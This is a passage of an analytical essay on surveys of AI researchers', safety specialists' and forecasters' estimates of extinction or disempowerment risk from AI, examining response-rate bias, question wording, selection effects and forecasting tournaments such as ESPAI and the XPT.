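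A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams made the opposite error, referring to the "one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns". One in six is about 16.7%, so this is presumably the mean of 16.2% from the basic question. Most readers will take it to describe a typical researcher, but the median answer was 5%, or one in twenty.

People who give these p(doom) figures aren't necessarily gloomy about AI. On the general question, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad one. On another question, more than half of respondents attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI to misunderstandings of AI research, either "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

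### What a 15% response rate can hide

All of these percentages describe only the people who replied, who made up 15% of those invited. If exactly half of them put the risk at 5% or more, that is 7.5% of all invitees. The views of the 85% who didn't reply are unknown, so the share of all invitees who put the risk that high could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents do, to 92.5%, if all of them do.

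In general, if r is the response rate and p is the share of respondents with some opinion, the share of all invitees who hold it must lie between

r × p and r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between these limits is 1 − r, regardless of how many people were invited. ESPAI had nearly four times as many respondents in 2023 as in 2022, but the gap was slightly wider because the response rate was below 2022's 17%.

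The limits are true but not very informative, because they allow for any behaviour by the people who didn't reply. It is more useful to ask how differently the two camps would have had to behave. The table still assumes an overall response rate of 15% and an even split among respondents.

| True share who would say 5% or more | Their response rate | Everyone else's response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 100% | 8% |
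| 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 40% | 19% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% |
| 92.5% | 8% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows are unrealistic because no survey gets a reply from every member of one camp, especially when the invitation doesn't mention the topic. A true share of 25% would require worried researchers to reply three times as often as the rest, which is possible but would need some explanation. A true share of 40% would require them to reply only 1.5 times as often, which would be hard to rule out from outside the survey.

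### Evidence that narrows the range

Unconcerned researchers may have started the survey, realized what it was about and left. In 2023 this could have had little effect on the results, because 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey, and 95% answered one of the extinction questions. Grace works through the worst case in the FAQ, in which the least concerned 5% dropped out before the end and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is also 5%. So many people gave exactly 5% that a fair amount of bias would not change the median.

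This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished the survey. But the extinction figures for the two years are almost the same, so the people who dropped out in 2022 probably didn't distort that year's figures much.

Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and human extinction came up only on the third. Counting all of them as answering below 5% on the general question would lower the share at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. But that would mean assuming they all left because they thought the danger was nonsense, which is extreme, since people abandon online forms for many reasons.

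Most non-respondents never opened the survey, and the evidence about them is less direct. Grace's best argument is that respondents who had given the subject little thought had a median of 5%, and such people are unlikely to have taken part because they were anxious about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, which is a rough upper limit on the share who were professional AI safety researchers. Safety researchers were probably more eager to reply than others, and a few wrote in to check that their colleagues had been invited, but there weren't enough of them to produce the median.

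The argument is better at excluding an influx of campaigners than the opposite bias, in which researchers who have thought about the subject and find it silly stay away. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be around 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have given a figure below 5%, and the other non-respondents are like the respondents, the true median is again at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%. So Grace is right that this many refusals would have little effect, but the 10% estimate is flimsy. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Twelve out of tens of thousands responded, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences that they expected from such research.

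The team also looked up public information about many of the people who hadn't replied, to see which groups were underrepresented. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so weighting them correctly would raise their share of the sample from about 7% to 10%, which can't change any percentage in the results by more than three or four points. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher figures for extinction than others did, so their lower response rate makes the survey slightly understate the field's concern.

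Together, this evidence makes a very large bias unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave 5% or more. If such people were about 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median would be just below 5%. Response rates for men and women differed by more than that ratio. It is reasonable to say that a typical published researcher puts the risk at a few per cent, but not to insist on 5% rather than 3%.

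### Critics of the questions and the organisers

Only 655 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about extinction within 100 years, because the team showed it to only about a quarter of them. Some critics mistakenly concluded that the rest had refused or skipped it. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the one skipped most often.

Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that some questions assumed AI would outperform humans, so people could use almost any answer to support alarming conclusions. He also said a careful analysis of the risks would be more useful than the survey's focus on how much to worry. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it.

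Dietterich is right about the general question, which did tell respondents to assume such AI. But the three extinction questions did not include that assumption, so a respondent who thought the technology would never arrive could answer 0%. The medians for those questions were just as high. Grace also points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. Neither point addresses Dietterich's wider complaint that a number without an analysis behind it is of little use to policymakers. AI Impacts mostly agrees, since it describes the answers as rough estimates that call for more dedicated study.

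Other critics suspect that the survey favours its funders. These were Open Philanthropy, the foundation Holden Karnofsky used to run, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on risks from advanced AI. Grace replies that the team has no need to please anyone because money for surveys like this has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend around $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while secretly trying to create it. This is a convincing reply to the charge of rigging the answers. But it doesn't address how funders can affect which questions get asked, without any dishonesty, by supporting people who ask about extinction rather than people who ask about something else.

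Researchers might also recognise the organisers and guess what the survey is about. During the 2022 round, Grace sent invitations with various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for warning about extinction. Before the reminders went out, about 8–9% of people replied, whichever logos they saw. Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. The similar rates do suggest that the names made no dramatic difference to how many people replied, though they could still have affected who replied. Better evidence is that the team found a median of at least 5% in every group they checked, including academics and industry researchers, who probably differ in how often they recognise the names.

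The most worrying objection is that people who write "5%" may mean a much lower probability. The organisers of the XPT asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. Some gave a percentage. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million.

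Grace replies that someone who really believes in a one-in-a-million risk but feels obliged to write a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or much more, and it would be strange if all of them meant tiny risks. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public, and those who have thought most about the subject give higher figures. These are sensible points, but nobody has tried the experiment on AI researchers. AI Impacts could easily do so by showing the lightning example to a random half of the respondents in its next survey.

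### What Grace concedes

In the FAQ, Grace lists three serious weaknesses. The first is that experts' predictions are inconsistent. In 2023, respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Other respondents, asked about every *occupation* instead, gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. The typical forecast put the "every task" milestone 17 years away when the team named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named years and asked for probabilities.

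Against that background, the agreement among the p(doom) questions is rather impressive, but it may arise because five per cent is a natural way to write "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". A person could give that answer to four different questions for that reason alone.

Grace also concedes that the extinction questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment. The team included disempowerment because they cared about any outcome that effectively ended humanity, even if people survived. Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, and Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. Journalists who shorten the result to "a 5% risk of extinction" may therefore be reporting a belief that many respondents don't hold.

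The remaining weakness is non-response, which AI Impacts could do more to measure. Grace suggests paying a random group of researchers much more than $50 to take part. If many more of them responded and their answers were the same as everyone else's, the 85% who didn't respond would be much less of a concern. If the additional respondents were less worried about AI, the size of the difference would show roughly how far to adjust the figures.

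### Other surveys of researchers

Other teams have surveyed similar groups, and Grace and colleagues compare three of those surveys with their own.

| Survey | Group | Replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome |
| 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 327 of 6,323 (5%) | 36% agreed that a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war this century was plausible |
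| 2023 | Computer science professors | 216 | 72% optimistic about where AI will end up, 17% pessimistic |

Grace and colleagues describe their results as "broadly in line" with earlier surveys on existential risk, but acknowledge that those surveys differ substantially from each other. Because the earlier results vary so much, almost any result would be in line with some of them.

The 2019 survey is the hardest to reconcile with ESPAI's results. Its respondents came from the same two conferences as ESPAI's in 2016 and 2022 and considered the same five outcomes, and its response rate was higher. Yet its median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in all three ESPAI rounds. Different organisers are unlikely to fully explain the gap, because two of the people behind the 2019 survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 one. The two medians are still much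 closer to each other than to the highest figures in Wikipedia's table. The gap between them gives a fair idea of how much a typical answer can vary between reasonable surveys of similar people.

The largest survey was published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL). Karanam, a member of the team, writes that over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries responded. According to AI Impacts, the response rate was 4%, which implies that the team invited about 100,000 people. Grace adds that the team excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires, chose the population in a way that outsiders can't easily follow, and doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. Grace isn't a neutral judge, having worked on a competing survey, but these claims are specific enough for readers to check.

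In this survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. RAI UK published Karanam's account under a headline with a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish made a stronger claim in the title *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). But researchers who named a different biggest worry may also worry about existential risk.

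ESPAI's results show how the two findings can both be true. When Grace and colleagues asked about eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. Asked for their single greatest worry, few of them would probably have named extinction, yet their median estimate of its probability was 5%. Open questions are useful for learning what is on researchers' minds, and direct questions for learning what they think of a danger they may not have had in mind.

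Non-response also matters more when the response rate is only 4%. If 3% of respondents named existential risk, the share of all invitees who would have done so could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. The upper figure is implausible, but the UCL team has less evidence than AI Impacts for ruling out the values in between.

Both surveys warn against listening only to famous people. Tech Brew (2025) quotes the UCL team as complaining that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views. This criticism applies to optimists who run AI companies as well as to doomers. As an example of that range, the article reports that 25% of respondents who work in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies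 to get the original creator's explicit permission.

Researchers may have become more cautious about AI since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster, and 27% preferred the current speed.

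This apparently large change over three years may be real, given how much AI has advanced. But the ESPAI respondents were considering AI progress in general rather than frontier systems, and they had no option to stop. A different group of researchers or a different response rate could also explain part of the gap. AI Impacts keeps its questions nearly identical from one round to the next to separate such effects from a real change of mind, so the missing 2024 results would still be useful.

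## Polls of safety specialists and other self-selected groups

AI Impacts tries to survey every author on a list, but many other polls survey people at an event, employer or community they chose to join, often because they worry about AI. Even with a clear question and a high response rate, such a poll can be poor evidence about anyone outside the group. The five polls below are ordered roughly from the group most strongly selected for concern to the least.

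### People who work on the danger

Conjecture, a London company that focuses on AI safety, polled its own staff in April 2023, and 23 people replied. Sala (2023), in *Conjecture internal survey*, reports that one question used almost the same wording as ESPAI's question about losing control of AI. The median answer was 70% and the mean was 59%. Six months later, ESPAI's respondents gave a median of 10% for nearly the same question. When the question also covered people misusing AI, the median among Conjecture's staff was 80%. No Conjecture respondent gave less than 10% on either question.

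The 23 respondents were employees of a safety company, not a sample of AI researchers. The wording and year were too close to ESPAI's to explain a sevenfold difference between the medians, so most of it must come from who answered.

The Summit on Existential Security, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, is a small event for people leading work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, the lowest was 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

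The summit's question didn't mention AI, so these figures aren't strictly p(doom)s. An attendee who feared an engineered pandemic could have included that risk in their answer, and one wrote that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

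The 2021 poll behind PauseAI's row for AI safety researchers covered an even broader outcome. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four (38%) replied. They estimated how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, for either of two reasons.

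| Reason | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity doesn't do enough technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% | 40% |

PauseAI seems to have used the 30% mean, since its row for safety researchers ranks well below Joep Meindertsma's 40%. That was the more cautious choice. But neither mean is an estimate of the probability of extinction, because a future could lose most of its value without anybody dying.

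The poll's organiser, who was in the field himself, overestimated how worried his colleagues were. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organisations would put the risk from too little research above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 who said they worked there (58%) did.

The results also depended on which specialists replied. Five people said they worked at MIRI, and their mean estimate of the risk from AI that doesn't do what its deployers wanted was 80%. Without them, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%. Around the same time, another team surveyed 75 people from a wider range of organisations, only one of whom gave MIRI as their employer. That survey found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, even though its definition included misuse, which should have raised the figures.

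MIRI's five respondents can't account for most of that gap. The answer format may have contributed. The other team offered a list of percentages with 14 choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. When the same team limited the question to the next 50 years, the median fell to 5%. A journalist could accurately have reported the median estimate among AI safety specialists as 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on which result they cited.

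### An audience and an industry

In March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that about 180 people came and 89 completed surveys both before and after. About half of the 89 worked outside academia.

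Kestin and Soares adapted ESPAI's basic question on extinction or severe disempowerment. They told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and had them choose from seven probability bands instead of writing in a number. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. Counting each answer as the midpoint of its band gives a mean of 50.5%, but the true mean could be almost ten points higher or lower. ESPAI's original question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

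The changes to the question probably explain some of the difference. The added assumption rules out most futures in which governments step in, and people with no idea what to answer may have chosen the middle band, which was labelled "roughly a coin flip".

Another question in the Harvard survey allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters used the same sentence, taken from a 2023 public statement. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the other polls, 70% of American voters agreed in 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Opinion may have shifted since then, but people who attend a talk on that book are also likely to be unusually interested in the danger.

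In September 2023 Amplify Partners, an investment firm, surveyed 841 people who build software with AI, including data scientists and ordinary software engineers. Their average p(doom) was about 40%, which Techopedia reported under the headline *AI Engineers Think There is a 40% Chance AI Kills Humanity*. But Amplify hadn't defined p(doom) or specified a time period, as the article notes further down, so respondents might have had anything from mass unemployment to extinction in mind. Most gave less than 50%, and 12% saw no chance of doom.

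PauseAI lists the result with a fair warning that the "survey methodology may be flawed", but still ranks it above the figure for AI safety researchers. This may give the impression that AI engineers are more worried than safety researchers. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, presents a later round of the survey with 1,048 respondents. According to the write-up of her talk, the results describe the respondents, not the industry. The write-up gives no new p(doom) figure.

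### Higher than the wider field, but in no neat order

| Group | Date | Replies | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture staff | April 2023 | 23 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from loss of control | 70% | 59% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | 59 published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| AI safety researchers | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | 30% | 40% |
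| Harvard audience | March 2026 | 89 of about 180 | Extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development is largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |
| AI engineers | September 2023 | 841 | "P(doom)", undefined | Under 50% | About 40% |

All five means are at least twice the 16.2% from ESPAI's basic question. Selection is the obvious explanation for Conjecture's high mean and a likely one for the other groups that came together because of AI risk.

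Selection for concern doesn't seem to be the only influence, however, because the figures don't fall from the top of the table to the bottom. The Harvard audience gave much higher answers than the summit's specialists, and the engineers' mean was also higher than the specialists'. Specialists may be less worried than members of the public who choose to attend an event about AI catastrophe, but the differences could also come from the questions. The Harvard question assumed that governments would do little, the summit's question asked about risk before a set date, and nobody knows what the engineers were estimating.

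The two polls also can't show whether specialists' fears eased as AI advanced. The safety researchers' median was 30% in 2021 and the summit attendees' was 25% in 2026, but the 2021 poll included futures that merely fell far short of their potential, and the two groups had different members. The same organisers would need to ask the same question again to find out whether opinions had changed.

### Who the summit's attendees represent

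The organisers described the respondents to the summit poll as "leaders and key thinkers in the x-risk [existential risk] and AI safety communities". One commenter objected that the guests mostly came from a cluster around effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He estimated that this cluster accounts for maybe 30% of thinking on the subject. He complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, told them to read memos by prominent members of the cluster, polled them, and presented the result as what the field's leaders believe.

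An organiser agreed that the guest list leaned that way but thought the memos had less influence. Attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. The disputed memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. They could easily have affected answers about where money should go, but they were less likely to have raised anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment.

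Another commenter named five groups outside that cluster: MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter objected more to the word "leaders", because any gathering that large has a few original thinkers and many people who aren't. He suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's strongest critics of the consensus.

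More guests from MIRI or PauseAI would probably have raised the median, and more academics would probably have lowered it. One commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't come to a summit on existential security. The 25% figure could therefore be too low or too high, depending on how the safety field is defined.

Interview studies have the same difficulty. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on interviews with people in the field, chosen partly for their range of opinions and backgrounds. Everyone approached was at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. Several interviewees criticised MIRI, which had little chance to answer.

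### Whether people who have studied the risk should count for more

The main defence of these polls is that selection is desirable if it selects for knowledge. People ask structural engineers about a creaking bridge, not a random sample of drivers. *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that the people closest to a technology will naturally be the first to notice that it is dangerous. The first people to worry about nuclear weapons were probably close to the relevant physics, and that was no reason to doubt them.

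This is a good argument for listening to AI researchers in general. It is weaker for safety specialists, because most of those physicists had chosen physics before anyone thought of an atomic bomb, while many safety specialists chose their work because they already feared AI. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* compares them to philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God. Studying the arguments may convince people, or believers may be more likely to take up the subject, and a poll of philosophers of religion can't show which is true.

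Field's 2025 survey tried to measure the link between knowledge and concern. Field invited mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, plus about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a fellowship. The 111 respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

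At least 37% of the experts must have heard of instrumental convergence, since the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it. The best-known result is the abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it, which leaves out the second group.

People who knew the safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Differences in familiarity account for only about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in those answers.

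A few safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. They made up 9% of respondents, or about ten people at most, and they rejected the claim much more firmly than the academics did. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, their answers alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, assuming a typical spread of scores. Familiarity and concern might have been almost unrelated among the other respondents.

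Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That may be true of some people, but the same correlation would appear if worry led people to read more about AI safety, or if friends working on it had made them both worried and well informed. Field also acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

An experiment within the survey was a better test of cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction or human-level AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading took less than five minutes, so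 the results can't show what years of study would do.

The Harvard event produced larger changes. Kestin and Soares found that nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates afterwards and none lowered them, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Hearing the case for doom apparently makes newcomers more worried, at least in the short term. But there was no comparison group, people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and a good talk by a sceptic might have moved them as far in the other direction.

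Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. This is some evidence against the idea that study reliably makes people more worried, though not strong evidence, since newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are probably more worried than most people who know as little as they do. ESPAI's respondents hadn't signed up for a talk about doom, and those who had thought a lot about the question gave a higher median, 9%, than the rest. That is still far below the summit attendees' 25%, so thinking a lot about the question doesn't seem to be enough to raise a typical researcher's estimate to a typical specialist's.

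People can also drop out partway through the arguments. *But have they engaged with the arguments* discusses this problem. Suppose the case for a high p(doom) has five steps, and at each step 70% of the remaining readers are convinced and continue, while the others lose interest. Of 1,000 people who start, 168 finish, all convinced. They can truthfully say that everyone who has fully engaged with the arguments agrees, even though 832 people stopped because they weren't convinced. This would happen whether the arguments were good or bad.

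One participant in that debate objected that this treats the matter as a question of whom to defer to and ignores the arguments themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". The objection seems right, because specialists' knowledge should show up in the quality of their reasons, which outsiders can examine, and a percentage adds little to those reasons.

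It would be easier to justify giving specialists' figures extra weight if studying the subject also changed the minds of people who hadn't chosen it. Researchers could test this by picking AI scientists at random and paying them to spend several weeks on the best arguments from both sides. If their estimates rose towards those of the summit attendees, the specialists' higher figures would seem more likely to reflect knowledge, but if they stayed near 5%, selection would be the better explanation.

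## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice rewarded people for spending weeks or months on the arguments for and against AI catastrophe, though it didn't pick them at random. It first did this in the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI; 15 studied long-run threats to humanity in general, and the rest worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change.

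### How the tournament worked

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other, and in the last stage each team looked at another team's forecasts and reasons. Participants could change their forecasts during the tournament, and each team wrote a summary of its main arguments.

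Forecasts for distant dates can't be checked soon enough to award prizes for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the people with the closest guesses scored highest. There is some evidence that people who do well at this are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether that holds for questions about the end of the century. Another weakness is that participants can earn full marks by correctly guessing forecasts that are themselves wrong.

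The two main questions about AI had exact definitions. These were the median answers for 2100.

| Outcome | Definition | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | AI causes human extinction or cuts the population to below 5,000 | 0.38% | 3% |

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the arguments behind the low figures for extinction. Many forecasters thought it would be extremely hard to kill all but 5,000 people. One team noted that two million live in the Sahara alone, and others doubted that an AI would have a reason to hunt down people in remote places. Someone could also expect AI to take permanent control and still give low probabilities on both questions, if they thought at least nine people in ten would survive.

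The medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the extinction question, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The estimates of the 29 AI experts who answered were closer together, and all but two were roughly one in a thousand or higher. With so few answers, their median of 3% could easily have been different if a few other people had taken part.

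Participants who were good at guessing other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. The best fifth of the AI experts, only about six of the 29, put catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts at guessing forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts together a lot, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another's views more than skill at forecasting.

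In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. Superforecasters gave a median of 1%. The same people had given 0.225% for extinction by AI, so Hadshar reports that the assumption more than quadrupled their estimate. AI experts went from 2% to 6%. But the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, didn't say that AI had to cause the extinction. In the main tournament, superforecasters had already put extinction from any cause at 1% and experts at 6%, the same figures as in the later survey, so the assumption may have changed people's estimates much less than it seems.

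### How recruitment may have shaped the expert group

To find experts, the organisers contacted university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history, a third settled disagreements, and the organisers offered places to the strongest candidates. Unlike a survey that samples from a list of AI researchers, this process considered only people who wanted to take part.

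One of the advertisements, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers worry about AI more than most people do. Anyone interested was asked to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts who took part had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11%. The difference between the two groups' forecasts is therefore partly due to their different social circles, and it may be weaker evidence than it appears of how expertise affects people's opinions.

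These connections probably raised the experts' estimates. Even so, the AI experts' 3% is lower than the median of 5% in ESPAI and far below the 25% among safety specialists at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, though both of those figures also include disempowerment.

The tournament may have missed people at both ends of the range of opinion. Researchers with no interest in existential risk had little reason to apply, and many busy researchers couldn't have spared four months. Some readers also complained that it lacked experts who could make a compelling case for AI risk.

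One reader of the results noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, because months of forecasting human extinction is an odder choice for a working scientist than for a hobby forecaster. The organisers could test part of this theory by comparing the first forecasts of people who left with those of people who stayed.

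### Percentages and "1 in X"

The XPT's organisers also ran the survey in which college graduates gave far lower risks when answering as "1 in X" than as percentages. The percentages came from 912 graduates. In the follow-up, people from the same pool first saw ten example probabilities, including death by lightning, a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

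| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

In the new format, the typical graduate thought a random baby was three times as likely to become president as AI was to wipe out humanity. It's hard to believe anyone holds both this opinion and the 2% one. Most of the graduates probably had no definite probability in mind and based their answers on the format of the question. A box for a percentage suggests an answer between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning strikes suggests that unlikely events have odds in the millions.

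The experiment changed the examples and the answer format together, so it can't show which mattered. A better design would have four groups, two for each answer format, one with the rare examples and one without. Commenters on the results disagreed about what this design would show, and one offered to bet on it.

It is also unclear how far the effect extends to the tournament's own participants. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected it to be smaller for them, since most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to using probabilities. A critic replied that the effect could be smaller and still very large, because the original was nearly a millionfold. If the AI experts' 3% fell by only a factor of 1,000, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

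In defence of ESPAI's percentages, Katja Grace also says in AI Impacts' FAQ that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that even if it is real, answers in the new format may be no more reliable than ordinary ones. She is right about the second point, because the rare examples could have pushed people's answers too low just as easily as the percentages pushed them too high. But this shows only that the percentages may be no worse than the alternative. If a change of format can move an answer this far, neither version is a good measure of what the graduates believed.

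### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the XPT materially changed the other's views, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments. Participants have offered some practical reasons. They had to divide their attention among 59 questions, they argued in written comments instead of conversation, and some had run out of energy by the time the two groups met. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype, and that he wasn't prepared to explain to them why he disagreed.

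In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up study on AI risk alone. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT. All of them had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. To find the 11 concerned participants, the team started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the chance above 10%.

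The question was about "existential catastrophe" due to AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

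The project was designed to find out why people at opposite ends of the debate disagree and whether discussion would change their minds. The team chose participants from both ends and left out those in the middle. The size of the gap between the medians results from that choice, so it would be a mistake to quote them as what superforecasters and experts in general believe.

The sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, including time reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of the sceptics had attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant also joined a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. Unfamiliarity with the arguments evidently wasn't why these sceptics gave low figures. The result is weaker evidence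 about sceptics in general, because the team had picked people who were still unconvinced after months of the XPT.

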